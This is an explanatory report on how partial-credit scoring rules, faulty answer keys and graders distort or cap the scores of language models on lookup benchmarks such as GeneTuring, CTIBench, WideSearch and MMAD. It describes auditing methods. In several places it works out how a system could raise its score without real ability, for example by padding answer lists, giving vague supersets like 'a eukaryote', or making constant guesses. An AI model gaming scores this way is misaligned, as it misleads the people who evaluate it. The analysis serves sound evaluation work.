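GRANOLA QA limits hedging by accepting only the answers on its list, but some of those answers are too vague. In a manual check of 124 questions, Yona and colleagues classed 6% of the examples as uninformative, such as "a music label" for a question about which music label represents a singer. Coarse answers are also easier to guess. A model might answer "Russia" because a person's name sounds Russian. This weakens the study's finding that accuracy with coarser answers hardly fell for obscure people and places, because some of that accuracy may be guesswork based on names.

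Much of the disagreement is about what the score should measure. If a programmer needs to know which version of NumPy introduced a feature, "1.5" may not be enough, and a benchmark of exact recall can fairly give it zero. But that zero is poor evidence that the model knows nothing about the subject. Concern that models will hedge is a good reason to refuse credit for "the twentieth century", but a much weaker reason to treat "August 1961" as a wrong date.

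### Whether these benchmarks have a scoring ceiling

None of these benchmarks has a demonstrated scoring ceiling like the one in GeneTuring's DNA alignment task. Their questions have exact answers in the form the key requires, so a system with the right information can give them. Haas and colleagues report that models score almost perfectly on *SimpleQA Verified* when they can use tools such as web search. The low scores without tools therefore reflect what the models can recall, not a limit in the marking.

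Errors in SimpleQA's answer key may slightly lower the highest score a model can reach. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty, for example because they have more than one right answer. Even if a model lost the mark on every faulty question, it could still score about 97%, far above the 42.7% of questions that the best model in the original paper answered correctly.

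On AA-Omniscience, the partial grade seems to lower leading models' accuracy only slightly. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions in the first version and answered 67.2% correctly. Its hallucination rate of 72.6% implies that it answered another 23.8% wrongly. The remaining 2.4% were presumably partial answers, so giving them full credit would raise its accuracy by only 2.4 points. That figure excludes incomplete answers that the grader marked as incorrect.

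Scoring rules could cap a system's results if its only source is less specific than the questions require. If a test asked for full birth dates and the source gave only the year for a fifth of the people, the system could score at most 80% under strict marking, or 90% if the year alone earned half marks. AA-Omniscience's rule against extra detail could also cap the score of a system whose source gives more digits than the answer key, though no published result shows this happening.

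## Do other database-lookup benchmarks have the same weakness?

Several other lookup benchmarks give partial credit in ways that distort their scores, but none has been shown to cap scores the way GeneTuring's human DNA alignment task does. More often, partial credit scores weak answers too highly or hides which kind of answer earned the marks. Full marks may be unreachable on some of these benchmarks, but that would be mainly because of the questions, the answer key or the grader.

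### GeneTuring's other half marks

The 2025 version of GeneTuring gives no half marks for human alignment, but it still gives them in four other tasks. In one of these, the model must name the gene ontology term that a list of genes has in common. (The Gene Ontology is a standard vocabulary for what genes do.) Shang and colleagues give 1 if any term in the response fully matches the single term in the answer key and 0.5 if one partly matches, but they don't define a partial match. Wrong terms don't lower the score, so a system that lists twenty terms has a better chance of full marks than one that gives only its best guess.

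In another task, the model must identify which species a DNA sequence comes from. The sequences come from humans, mice, rats, chickens, zebrafish, worms and yeast. Naming the exact species earns 1, and a "correct superset" earns 0.5. The partial credit is probably meant for answers such as "mouse or rat", since closely related species share many sequences.

The last two tasks require a program that finds the chromosome or the species. The program scores 1 if its output matches the answer key. It scores 0.5 if its output is wrong but it runs and either uses a relevant database or performs an alignment. A program that returns the wrong chromosome can therefore score 0.5, while a system that names the same wrong chromosome directly scores 0.

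### What the two summary scores reward

Two formulas describe Shang and colleagues' "accuracy" and overall score. Let *f* and *h* again be the shares of answers with full and half marks, and let *z* be the share of definite answers that are entirely wrong. The remaining responses either admit that the system can't answer or show that it misunderstood the question. Then

"accuracy" = *f* + *h*

overall score = *f* + *h*/2 − *z*.

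An admission of ignorance adds nothing to either score.

All seven species in the species task are eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus. Read literally, these rules would count "a eukaryote" as a correct superset of every answer in the key, so a system could give that answer every time without looking at the DNA.

| Responses in the species task | Mean mark | "Accuracy" | Overall score |
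|---|---|---|---|
| "A eukaryote" every time | 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Right species 70% of the time, wrong species 30% | 0.70 | 70% | 0.40 |
| Right species 70% of the time, "I can't tell" 30% | 0.70 | 70% | 0.70 |
| "I can't tell" every time | 0 | 0% | 0 |

On both published summaries, the useless system beats the one that identifies 70% of the sequences, but it loses on the plain mean. This comparison is a hypothetical test of the rule as written. No system is known to have answered this way, and the people who marked the responses by hand might not have given such answers credit.

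The overall score also affects how a system should answer when it is unsure. If it has probability *p* of naming the right species, a definite answer scores *p* − (1 − *p*) on average and a superset scores 0.5, so naming the species is better only if *p* is above 0.75. For a sequence that could belong to a mouse or a rat, "a rodent" is a reasonable answer and should score higher than a coin toss. But every superset scores 0.5, however little it narrows down the answer. Gemini Advanced responded that it could not determine the exact organism from such a short sequence. That honest response scores 0, while "a eukaryote" would score 0.5.

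The penalty for errors is still useful, because it separates a system that guesses from one that admits ignorance. And readers can combine the two summaries to recover the share of half marks:

*h* = 2 × ("accuracy" − overall score − *z*).

Shang and colleagues report a hallucination rate, the share of understood questions that scored zero. For a system that understood every question, this rate is *z*. The formula gives *h* = 1 for the system that always answers "a eukaryote" and *h* = 0 for the one that is right 70% of the time.

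"Accuracy" is most misleading for the programming tasks. If a model wrote 100 programs that all ran an alignment but returned the wrong chromosome, its "accuracy" would be 100%. The paper lists GPT-4o both among the most accurate models on these tasks and among those that often wrote incorrect or non-functional code. These statements may refer to different versions of GPT-4o, with and without web access, but both could also be true of one version, since a program can earn credit without finding the right answer.

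These rules matter beyond the original paper because other researchers rely on the benchmark. *GeneGenie*, a study of a biomedical question-answering system, uses GeneTuring as its main test.

### Credit for a related culprit

Security analysts try to identify the group behind a cyberattack by comparing the attack's methods and targets with those of known groups. *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a lookup task with 50 published threat reports. It replaced the names of the attackers and their campaigns with placeholders and asked models to name the group.

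An answer is correct if it gives the group's name or one of its aliases. For a report on CHRYSENE, an Iranian espionage group, ChatGPT-4 answered "OilRig", another name for the same group. An answer is "plausible" if it names a related group. For a report on MuddyWater, ChatGPT-4 answered "APT35", a different group that also operates from Iran and has some of the same targets. The benchmark reports the share of answers that are correct and the share that are correct or plausible, so the second, more lenient score gives full credit for naming a related group.

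By definition, an answer is plausible only if the report lacks the details needed to identify the group, but the program that applies the definition doesn't check this. It starts from the model's answer and follows links between aliases and related groups, taken from two public databases, until it reaches the right group or runs out of links. It can follow any number of links, so a group connected to the right one only through other groups also counts. A model that overlooks decisive evidence in a report can therefore get credit for naming a related group.

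The last column of the table is the difference between the two published scores.

| Model | Correct (%) | Correct or plausible (%) | Plausible only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 52 | 86 | 34 |
| LLAMA3-70B | 52 | 80 | 28 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 44 | 62 | 18 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38 | 74 | 36 |
| LLAMA3-8B | 28 | 36 | 8 |

Giving credit for plausible answers breaks the tie at the top, putting ChatGPT-4 six points, or three reports, ahead of LLAMA3-70B. It also moves Gemini-1.5 ahead of ChatGPT-3.5. By the formula for a rank reversal, those two swap places once a plausible answer earns more than 6/18, or a third, of a mark. The gap between the best and worst models grows from 24 points to 50 because the weakest model rarely named even a related group.

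The effect is different for newer models. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten of them on the same task for *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86% under strict marking and 94% with plausible credit, while GPT-5.4 scored 74% and 86%, so Claude's lead shrank from 12 points to 8. Claude could gain at most 14 points because it was already right on 86% of the reports, whereas Llama-3.3, in third place, gained 26, rising from 44% to 70%. The gap between the best and worst models stayed at 80 points. Only one pair changed order, with Primus-Nemotron, a model specialised in cybersecurity, moving from four points behind Gemma-4 to six points ahead.

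If the strict score rejected aliases, part of the increase comes from correct answers under another name rather than from related groups. The audit is inconsistent on this, describing the score in one place as accepting aliases and in another as requiring an exact match.

CTIBench's successor, *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025), dropped plausible credit and counted only the right group. It used 100 new reports. GPT-5 identified 39% of the groups, or 63% when it could search the web. Newer models' results suggest that the stricter rule explains only a small part of the drop in scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 47% on AthenaBench, 39 points below its strict score on CTIBench, and plausible credit had added only 8 points to that strict score. Most of the difference must have other causes, such as harder reports, the handling of aliases or the way AthenaBench rewrites each report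 as a short list of facts.

AthenaBench still gives partial credit elsewhere. One of its tasks asks models to rate the severity of software flaws, which the key takes from a public database. The severity scores in the data run from 2.3 to 10, a range of 7.7 points, and the task score is

1 − (average error)/7.7.

GPT-5's score of 85.4% means that its ratings were off by 1.1 points on average, not that it rated 85.4% of the flaws correctly. A system that rated every flaw 6.2 would never be off by more than 3.9 points, so it would score at least 49% without reading anything. The task makes up a sixth of AthenaBench's combined score, so this system would add at least eight points to that score.

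### Long tables and short lists

Some web-search benchmarks require a whole set of facts instead of one. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 requests for tables, half in English and half in Chinese. One request is for every concert Taylor Swift gave on tour between January 2010 and May 2025, with the date, tour, country, city and venue. The reference answer has 533 rows and five columns, or 2,665 cells.

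The benchmark reports three scores. The success rate is the share of tables that match the answer key completely. Row F1 counts a row as right only if all its cells are right, and cell F1 (which the paper calls "item F1") counts each cell separately. An agent that finds every concert but gets one venue wrong has a cell F1 of 0.9996 and a row F1 of 0.998, but its table counts as a failure in the success rate.

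| System | Complete tables (%) | Row F1 (%) | Cell F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, several agents | 5.1 | 37.8 | 57.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, commercial product | 4.3 | 36.6 | 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, several agents | 3.6 | 38.5 | 62.2 |
| One person working alone | 20.0 | 69.2 | 82.4 |

The models are from 2025, and current ones probably do better, so the differences between the columns are more informative than the scores themselves. The choice of score also changes the models' ranking. OpenAI o3 completed the most tables, but Claude Sonnet 4 got more individual facts right. The human figures come from ten people who answered two questions each, so a success rate of 20% means four complete tables.

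Complete tables are rare partly because the tables are long, with an average of 939 cells in the English ones. If an agent got each cell right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it would complete a table of that length less than once in 10,000 attempts. At 0.999, it would succeed 39% of the time. Real errors tend to occur together, for example when an agent misses a whole tour, so these figures only illustrate how quickly small error rates add up.

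Systems give complete answers much more often when the answers are shorter. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 questions whose answers are single facts or lists. One asks in which years from 2020 to 2023 Nvidia's share price and the US economy both grew by more than a given amount, so its answer has at most four parts. Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent answered about 66% of the questions completely, and GPT-5 Pro about 65%. Their average F1 scores must be at least as high, because every complete answer has an F1 of 1.

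F1 and the rate of complete answers also reward different behaviour. As with SimpleQA's F-score, adding a doubtful entry raises F1 on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. An agent with an F1 of 0.6 would therefore raise its score on average by adding an entry with a 35% chance of being right. But to maximise its chance of a complete answer, the agent should add only entries that are more likely right than wrong.

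DeepSearchQA guards against this by classifying each response as fully correct, fully incorrect, partially correct, or correct with extra wrong answers. The last category shows which agents pad their lists. On questions with one answer, the benchmark also treats a padded response as a failure, such as "Canberra or Sydney" for the capital of Australia, which the F1 formula would score at 0.67.

*DeepWideSearch* (2025) adds to WideSearch's scores an F1 for the columns that identify each row, which shows whether an agent found the right people, places or events before filling in their details. This is like reporting chromosomes and positions separately in DNA alignment. *WideSeek-R1* (2026) reports the original three scores. *FALCA* (2026), a study of how to train search agents, uses cell F1 for the English half of WideSearch. That figure alone doesn't show how often an agent delivers a table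 that needs no correction.

### When the reference query is wrong

Text-to-SQL benchmarks test whether a system can turn a question into a database query. They commonly score the query by running it and comparing its result with that of a reference query. The scoring rule can require identical results or give partial credit for shared rows.

In an invented example, a system must list the customers who placed an order in 2024. The correct list has 100 people, but the reference query leaves out December by mistake and returns only 90 of them. A system that writes the correct query scores 0 if the results must be identical, but under F1, which gives partial credit, it scores 2 × 90/(100 + 90), or about 0.95.

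If a tenth of the reference queries have a fault of this size, a system that answers every question correctly can score at most 0.90 with exact matching and 0.995 with F1. Partial credit nearly removes the limit caused by the faulty queries. But it also makes the faults harder to find, as it did in DNA alignment, because a score of 0.95 on one of these questions looks like a small mistake by the system.

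### Ceilings and lost information

Only DNA alignment has a demonstrated ceiling on scores, because its published marks and search results show both the limit and its cause. In the cases marked "possible" below, a correct answer could lose marks, but no published result shows that this limits scores. In the remaining cases, systems can earn full marks, but the score combines answers of very different quality.

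| Case | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GeneTuring, human DNA alignment with half marks | Demonstrated ceiling | The search tool does not return the key's positions |
| GeneTuring, gene ontology | Possible ceiling | Several related terms may fit the same genes |
| CTIBench and AthenaBench, exact group only | Possible ceiling | A report may not contain enough evidence |
| WideSearch, complete tables | Possible ceiling | One grading error can fail a correct table |
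| Text-to-SQL with faulty reference queries | Possible ceiling | Correct results differ from the key |
| GeneTuring, species and programming | Loss of information | Vague answers and failed programs count as "accurate" |
| CTIBench, correct or plausible | Loss of information | A related group counts as much as the right one |
| AthenaBench, severity | Loss of information | A constant guess earns about half the marks |
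| WideSearch and DeepSearchQA, F1 | Loss of information | The average hides how many answers are complete |

The possible ceiling in the gene ontology task is the easiest to avoid, because a system that finds several suitable terms can list them all and needs only one full match.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's strict score of 86% on threat reports suggests that at least 43 of CTIBench's 50 reports contain enough evidence to identify the group. However, the original reports may have been in the model's training data, and if that helped, the score does not prove that someone could identify the group from the report alone. In 2024, Alam and colleagues found signs of such an effect. ChatGPT-4 identified 58% of the groups in reports from before its training data ended and 42% in later ones, though with so few reports this difference could be chance.

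In WideSearch, the possible ceiling comes from the automatic grader, which agreed with human judgements 98% of the time. The remaining errors hardly affect cell F1, but they could matter a great deal for complete tables, because a single correct cell marked wrong makes a table of 939 cells fail. However, the errors probably cluster in cells that are hard to judge, such as translated names, and the four tables completed by people working alone show that correct tables can pass. Wong and colleagues add that several people who check each other's work can complete nearly every table. Because they built the answer key in much the same way, this is better evidence that the tables can be completed than that the grader rarely rejects a correct one.

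## How can one tell that a plateau comes from the scoring rule?

Different systems can stall at the same score because the scoring rule withholds the full mark, their data source lacks some answers, the key contains errors, or they share a real weakness. Five checks help distinguish these causes: counting the marks, comparing different systems, re-scoring the responses under a strict and a lenient rule, sending correct answers through the grader, and reading the half-marked answers. Each can mislead when used alone. The checks mostly need stored responses and the grader's code, so they take much less work than a new evaluation.

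### Find the scoring code

The first step is to find the code that produced the score, because a paper's description of the scoring may be incomplete or wrong. Berriche and colleagues compared the documentation of eight cybersecurity benchmarks with the released code on nine settings each, including the prompt, the limit on answer length, the scoring rule and the method of averaging. Documentation and code agreed on 28 of the 72 settings. The documentation left 36 undefined, and for the other eight, the documentation and the release conflicted or did not define the same procedure. In AthenaBench, for example, the constant 7.7 in the formula for severity ratings appears in a configuration file but not in the paper, so readers can't recompute the score from the paper alone.

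The audit then ran ten models on 48,662 questions to measure how such settings affect the results. Some settings alone changed a model's score by more than 80 points. Several of these cases appear below because their scores look like model failures but have other causes.

### Count the full, partial and zero marks

A mean score combines full and partial marks, so the first check is to count them separately. The table does this for three tasks with 50 questions each. In GeneTuring's human DNA alignment task, the system must find a sequence's position, and in its gene location task, the system must find a gene's chromosome. In the third task, from GeneHop, the system is given a DNA sequence and must list the aliases (other names) of the gene that contains it. The mark is the share of the aliases in the answer key that the response includes. The counts for the Qwen2.5 models come from Chen and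 colleagues, and those for GeneGPT follow from the results of Jin and colleagues. The last two columns are recalculated from the counts.

| Task and system | Full | Partial | Zero | Score | Partial marks count 0 | Partial marks count 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human DNA alignment, Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 45 | 5 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Gene location, GeneGPT (slim prompt) | 33 | 0 | 17 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
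| Gene location, Qwen2.5 72B | 36 | 0 | 14 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Sequence gene alias, Qwen2.5 72B | 16 | 27 | 7 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| Sequence gene alias, Qwen2.5 32B | 34 | 8 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

The first row shows the warning pattern of no full marks, many partial marks and few zeros. If the full mark were only difficult, a system that comes close on 45 questions should sometimes earn it. If each of the 45 answers independently had a 10% chance of earning the full mark, the chance of seeing none would be 0.9⁴⁵, or less than 1%. A count of zero out of 45 is compatible with a true rate of at most about 6%.

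This pattern shows that something keeps the system from the full mark, but it does not identify the cause, since a system with a real and consistent weakness would produce the same counts. A reader may also miss a ceiling that affects only some questions, because the system still earns full marks on the others.

The counts must also add up to the number of questions. On a CTIBench task that asks for the type of weakness behind a software flaw, Berriche and colleagues found that the released program left out responses it could not read. It could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses, both correct, and reported a score of 100%. Counting all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%. Gemma-4 scored 70.9% after Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompt, the settings and the grading, so neither figure measures the model's knowledge well.

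### Compare very different systems

If the scoring rule sets the limit, strong and weak systems should both score just below a value that the rule predicts. In the alignment task this value is 0.50, and most of the systems that searched successfully scored between 0.44 and 0.48. Such bunching is easy to see in a published table, but it is weak evidence about the cause, as GeneTuring's gene location task shows.

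Gene location also has a plateau. GeneGPT scored 0.66 with its slim prompt, and so did three of the four versions of OpenBioLLM. But this task gives no partial credit. An answer such as "chr2" either matches the key or scores zero, so 0.66 means 33 right answers and 17 wrong ones.

Jin and colleagues classed all 17 of GeneGPT's errors as cases where the system sent the right kind of request but the reply did not contain the answer. They describe such questions as unanswerable with NCBI's databases. Chen and colleagues examined one OpenBioLLM version by hand and also attributed all 17 of its errors to insufficient information in the retrieved data. If *u* is the share of affected questions and each gets a mark of zero, the formula for the reachable maximum gives 1 − 17/50 = 0.66, which equals the observed score.

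But "unanswerable" is too strong. With an improved prompt, the two Qwen2.5 models answered 35 and 36 of the same questions correctly, scoring 0.70 and 0.72, so they must have answered at least two and three, respectively, of the questions GeneGPT got wrong. The search explains part of the difference, because a request that does not sort the records by relevance can miss the right gene, as Chen and colleagues found with RGS16. GeneGPT's prompt included the sorting option in its worked examples but not in its written instructions, an omission that Chen and colleagues corrected.

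Hong and Trejo Banos report a best average of 98.26% for Nano Bio-Agents, which implies a score of at least 0.84 on gene location. They corrected the answer key and excluded nine questions, which may have helped, but the result suggests that NCBI's databases contain the answers to most of the gene location questions. The plateau at 0.66 therefore comes from how the earlier systems searched, and a better search can raise the score without any change to the marking.

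Similar scores can also be a coincidence. The new Bing, which relied on web pages instead of these databases, scored 0.61 on gene location. With 50 questions, a score of 0.66 has a standard error of about 0.07, so two systems with quite different abilities can easily score within a few hundredths of each other.

Comparing which questions the systems fail is more informative than comparing their totals. If two systems each fail 17 of 50 questions independently, they should have about six failures in common (17 × 17/50). If they share nearly all 17, the failures probably have a common cause outside the language models. Some questions are harder than others for every system, so an overlap somewhat above six is only weak evidence of such a cause.

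The systems compared also have to differ in the component that might be causing the plateau. Replacing Codex with Qwen2.5 changed the language model but kept the same search, so the unchanged alignment score suggests that the model isn't the cause. The cause could still be either the search or the scoring rule. Finding out which would require running a system that searches the hg38 assembly directly and seeing whether it earns full marks.

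### Re-score with partial credit at both extremes

The third check is to score the same responses twice, first with partial answers worth nothing and then with partial answers worth a full mark. The last two columns of the table show the results, and the difference between them is the share of responses marked partially correct. For Qwen2.5 72B on alignment, the score can be anywhere from 0 to 0.90, so the published 0.45 depends almost entirely on how much credit the rule's writers chose to give partial answers. For gene location the two results are identical, so partial credit can't be the cause of that plateau.

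In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) applied the same method to a different part of the scoring. They studied multiple-choice benchmarks for models that read images and text. A program has to extract the chosen option from each response, and the benchmarks differ in what the program does when it can't find one. Some mark the response wrong, some pick an option at random, and some pick the option whose spelling is closest to the response.

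The main test used MMAD, a benchmark about defects in industrial products, with 1,670 two-option questions. Hasan and Lwowski ran five open models, stored one response from each model to each question, and changed only the rule for unreadable responses. MMAD's own program picks the option whose spelling is closest to the response, however distant the match. Asked whether a part was defective, one model replied "The object is a nail", which the program matched to "Yes" and marked correct.

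| Model | Unreadable responses (%) | Score if these are wrong (%) | Score with the closest option (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 29 | 44.4 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37 | 52.2 | 74.1 |
| Three other models | 0 | same | same |

The rule changed the scores of two models by 21 and 22 points and left the other three unchanged. This shows how much a single unreported rule can contribute to a score, though it is not a case of partial credit, because all the marks are 1 or 0. The problem is easy to miss because a benchmark maker who tests only models that follow the answer format will see no difference between the rules.

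Two people and a language model reviewed 110 of the unreadable responses to find out which result was closer to the truth. The tested model had committed to an option in only 23% of them, and in 17% it had stated the correct answer in words, such as "No." The strict rule gave credit for none of the 110 responses and the lenient rule for 72%, so the strict rule was much closer to the correct figure of 17% for this sample.

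The true score does not always lie between the two results. On PMC-VQA, a benchmark of medical images, the official program also looks for the option with the closest spelling, but it does this even when a response already contains a readable letter. It sometimes replaced a correct choice with a different option, and Llama scored 19 points lower than when only the letters were read. Re-scoring partial credit at 0 and 1 has a similar limit. The interval covers every possible weight for answers given partial credit, but a correct answer that the grader marked zero still counts as zero at both ends.

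For the same reason, a narrow interval doesn't prove that the marking is sound. Hasan and Lwowski tested a reasoning model, which writes out its thoughts before answering. All its responses on MMAD contained a readable letter, so the rule for unreadable responses had no effect. But the model tended to repeat the list of options before choosing one. Eleven of the thirteen versions of MMAD's test program keep the last letter in the response, and the model scored 78.4% under that rule. The other two keep the first letter, which gave a score of 68.9%.

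### Send correct answers through the grader

The most direct way to find a scoring ceiling is to give the grader answers that are known to be right. If some of them score below full marks, the mean score of the whole set estimates the highest score a model can reach. In the alignment task, one answer is enough to show that the rule can mark down a correct answer. The worked example in GeneGPT's prompt includes a position that is exactly right in the CHM13 assembly, but it scores 0.5 under the 2023 rule.

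Someone should produce the correct answers without looking at the key, using a method available to the tested systems. The query code in Nano Bio-Agents, which doesn't use a language model, is one such method. It identifies the type of task by comparing the question's wording with stored questions, then extracts the gene name or sequence for the request to NCBI. A match between its answers and the rebuilt key shows that full marks are possible, but both could contain the same error. An independent program that aligns DNA to hg38 would be a stronger check on the alignment answers.

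The test answers should also look like real responses. The scoring program for ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B)." and picks a random option when it can't read the response. In Hasan and Lwowski's tests, it failed to read 507 of Llama's responses, 460 of which contained the letter in parentheses. Llama's score rose from 44.8% to 74.3% when both forms were accepted and the remaining unreadable responses were marked wrong. Running a few correct answers with parentheses through the program would have revealed the problem.

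Submitting the answer key to the grader is a useful minimum check, but it tests only whether the grader accepts the key's own wording. It would have missed the problem in the alignment task, where every reference answer matches itself. It is also worth testing responses that should earn no credit, such as "The object is a nail", an empty response or a refusal. If the grader gives them credit, the unearned marks can raise a score and hide a ceiling.

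A modest number of test answers is enough to reveal a common fault in the grader, but not a rare one. If *n* randomly chosen correct answers all earn full marks, the grader would probably reject less than 3/*n* of all correct answers. That limit is about 6% with 50 answers and 1% with 300.

### Read the half-marked answers

The counts and intervals show how much of a score depends on partial credit. To find out why the answers lost marks, someone has to read them and sort each half-credit answer into one of the groups described at the beginning: the question was underspecified, the answer was true but less precise than the key, the key was wrong, or the system made a real mistake.

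In the alignment task, a reader can objectively check why an answer lost half a mark by looking up the sequence in several assemblies. If the system's position is correct in one of them, the answer lost the half mark because assemblies number positions differently. If the position is correct in none of them, the system may have invented it or misread the search results. If 30 randomly chosen half-marked answers all lost the half mark for the same reason, other reasons probably account for less than 10% of the rest.

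Readers who know the expected answer tend to see it in a vague response, so Hasan and Lwowski showed their readers only the question, the options and the response, without the answer key or the grader's verdict. The readers decided which option, if any, the model had chosen. Two readers agreed on 38 of 40 responses. Hasan and Lwowski estimate that the whole procedure takes about one working day per benchmark.

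Reading some of the responses that received zero or full marks also helps. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on SecEval, a cybersecurity benchmark. The benchmark limited answers to five tokens, but the service that ran the model required a limit of at least sixteen, so it rejected all 2,189 requests. The grader then searched the error messages for the letters A to D and occasionally found the right one. With a limit of sixteen tokens, the model scored 81.4%. A reader who opened any of the stored responses would have seen an error message and known that the original score did not measure the model's knowledge.

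Reading the errors also has a weakness, because the conclusion depends on how the reader applies the categories. Chen and colleagues knew about the mismatch between assemblies and had a category for problems with the evaluation, but they put only one of OpenBioLLM's 50 alignment errors there and the other 49 under missing information.

### Real partial ability

Genuinely incomplete answers can produce nearly the same counts of partial and full marks as a scoring ceiling. On the gene alias task, Qwen2.5 72B earned partial marks on 27 of 50 questions and full marks on 16. Its score could be anywhere between 0.32 and 0.86 depending on the weight of a partial answer, a range wide enough to suggest a problem with the rule.

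The smaller Qwen2.5 model's results show that the scoring rule did not cause this plateau. That model used the same databases and style of prompt and earned full marks on 34 questions, so it was possible to find complete lists of aliases. Chen and colleagues report that OpenBioLLM gives partial answers on this task because it finds some of the aliases in its first search and stops without making the further requests needed to complete the list. The partial marks for those answers therefore reflect a real shortcoming in the system.

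The comparison also shows how differently the two models answer. The smaller model leads by 0.68 to 0.32 if only complete lists count, but the larger one would lead by 0.86 to 0.84 if any correct alias received a full mark. The formula for a rank reversal gives a tie when every partial answer receives about 0.95 of a mark, so almost any reasonable weight favours the smaller model.

One can therefore check whether any system on the same route earns full marks on the questions that others answer only partly. A single clear success shows that the rule allows full marks, but the lack of one does not show that the rule prevents them, because all the systems may share a weakness. On alignment, no system earned full marks by searching the general collection, and the positions in the search results were needed to show that the marking and the search were responsible, rather than a common failure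 of reasoning.

### Faulty answer keys

Faulty keys produce partial marks when an answer has several parts. One SecEval question asks about the security risks of a web application, and its key lists two of the four options, A and D. The models' most common answer was all four. An automatic check against published security guidance indicated that the key omits at least one correct option. If all four are correct, a complete answer scores zero under SecEval's exact matching and would score 0.50 under the Jaccard index.

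Scattered errors of this kind produce a different pattern of scores from the one in the alignment task. Suppose five of 50 keys are faulty and a correct answer to each earns half a mark. A perfect system would get 45 full marks and five half marks, for a score of 0.95, and other strong systems would lose marks on the same five questions. To produce 45 half marks and no full marks, nearly every key would have to be faulty in the same way. Keys can share a fault if they follow a convention that the questions do not mention, as GeneTuring's do with hg38.

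Agreement among models does not prove that the answer key is wrong. Berriche and colleagues tested this on their eight benchmarks by flagging each question for which at least half of the models with readable answers chose the same answer and the key had a different one. A version of GPT-5.4 that could search authoritative sources checked 998 of the 1,140 flagged questions.

| Result of the check | Questions | Share (%) |
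|---|---|---|
| The key is right | 653 | 65.4 |
| The key is wrong and the models are right | 238 | 23.8 |
| Both are wrong | 16 | 1.6 |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1 |

One of the confirmed errors is in a question about the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The key gives 60 bytes, but most models correctly answered 52. In about two thirds of the checked cases, however, the key was right, so when the models agreed on a different answer, they had usually made the same mistake. The 23.8% applies only to questions on which the models' answers differed from the key, so the error rate of the benchmarks as a whole must be much lower.

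### Upper asymptotes in item response theory

Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing that can describe a ceiling mathematically. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each item from the whole table of right and wrong answers. A common version with four parameters gives the probability of a right answer as

P(θ) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

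Here θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. The parameter *a* sets how steeply the probability rises with ability, and *c* is the probability that a very weak test-taker guesses correctly. The probability approaches *d*, the upper asymptote, as ability increases. Simpler versions of the model fix *d* at 1, which assumes that a sufficiently able test-taker will always succeed. A value below 1 means that even the most able test-takers sometimes fail.

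For a whole task, the highest expected score is the average of the items' upper asymptotes. If 33 gene location questions have *d* = 1 and the other 17 have *d* = 0 for a given search method, the limit is 0.66. Half marks need two curves for each item, one for earning at least half a mark and one for earning the full mark. If their upper asymptotes are *d*₁ and *d*₂, the expected mark approaches

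0.5 × *d*₁ + 0.5 × *d*₂

as ability increases. In the alignment task, a very able system on the usual route always finds the chromosome (*d*₁ = 1) and never matches the key's position (*d*₂ = 0), which gives 0.50.

Land and Bikel used item response theory to look for faulty items in language model benchmarks. The method suits that purpose because an item that strong systems fail as often as weak ones may be faulty. Estimating an upper asymptote is harder, since weak and average systems provide almost no information about it. The table compares two invented items that can't be answered by guessing (*c* = 0). One has a ceiling (*a* = 1, *b* = 0, *d* = 0.5), and the other is more difficult but has no ceiling (*a* = 0.83, *b* = 1.3, *d* = 1).

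| Ability θ | Item with a ceiling of 0.5 | Harder item without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| −1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.90 |

The two items are practically indistinguishable up to an ability of 0. The ceiling is visible only in the scores of systems well above that level, and a new benchmark may have few such systems.

To calculate the minimum number of systems needed to notice a ceiling, suppose they are all so able that they would always succeed on an item without one. If *d* is 0.5, five such systems would all succeed only 3% of the time, so five are usually enough. Bringing that probability below 5% takes 29 systems if *d* is 0.9 and 59 if *d* is 0.95. A real analysis needs more, because it must estimate the abilities and the other parameters from the same data. Systems that share a language model or a search tool also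 count for less than the same number of independent ones.

GeneTuring's published results cover perhaps a dozen configurations that search in nearly the same way, which is too few to estimate small ceilings on single items. A large ceiling, like the one on alignment, can be found by counting full marks, without fitting a statistical model. An estimate of *d* would not identify the cause of a ceiling, since a faulty answer key, missing data and a scoring rule can all produce the same curve.

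### What software can check

A program can count the marks, report how many responses the grader could not parse, and re-score stored responses under several rules. Berriche and colleagues released Sayf-Eval, a package that runs cybersecurity benchmarks with explicit settings and uses a language model to extract and grade the answers. Hasan and Lwowski released their code, stored responses and human labels for the same kind of audit.

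The language models in these audits made few errors overall and more on difficult cases.

| Automatic step | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Grading, random responses (Berriche and colleagues) | Human check | 80 of 80 |
| Grading, difficult responses (Berriche and colleagues) | Two people, after resolving differences | 113 of 120 |
| Grading, nearly all responses of nine models (Berriche and colleagues) | A second language model | 99.6% |
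| Checking flagged answer keys (Berriche and colleagues) | Two people, after resolving differences | 46 of 50 |
| Identifying the chosen option (Hasan and Lwowski) | Human label | 127 of 130 |

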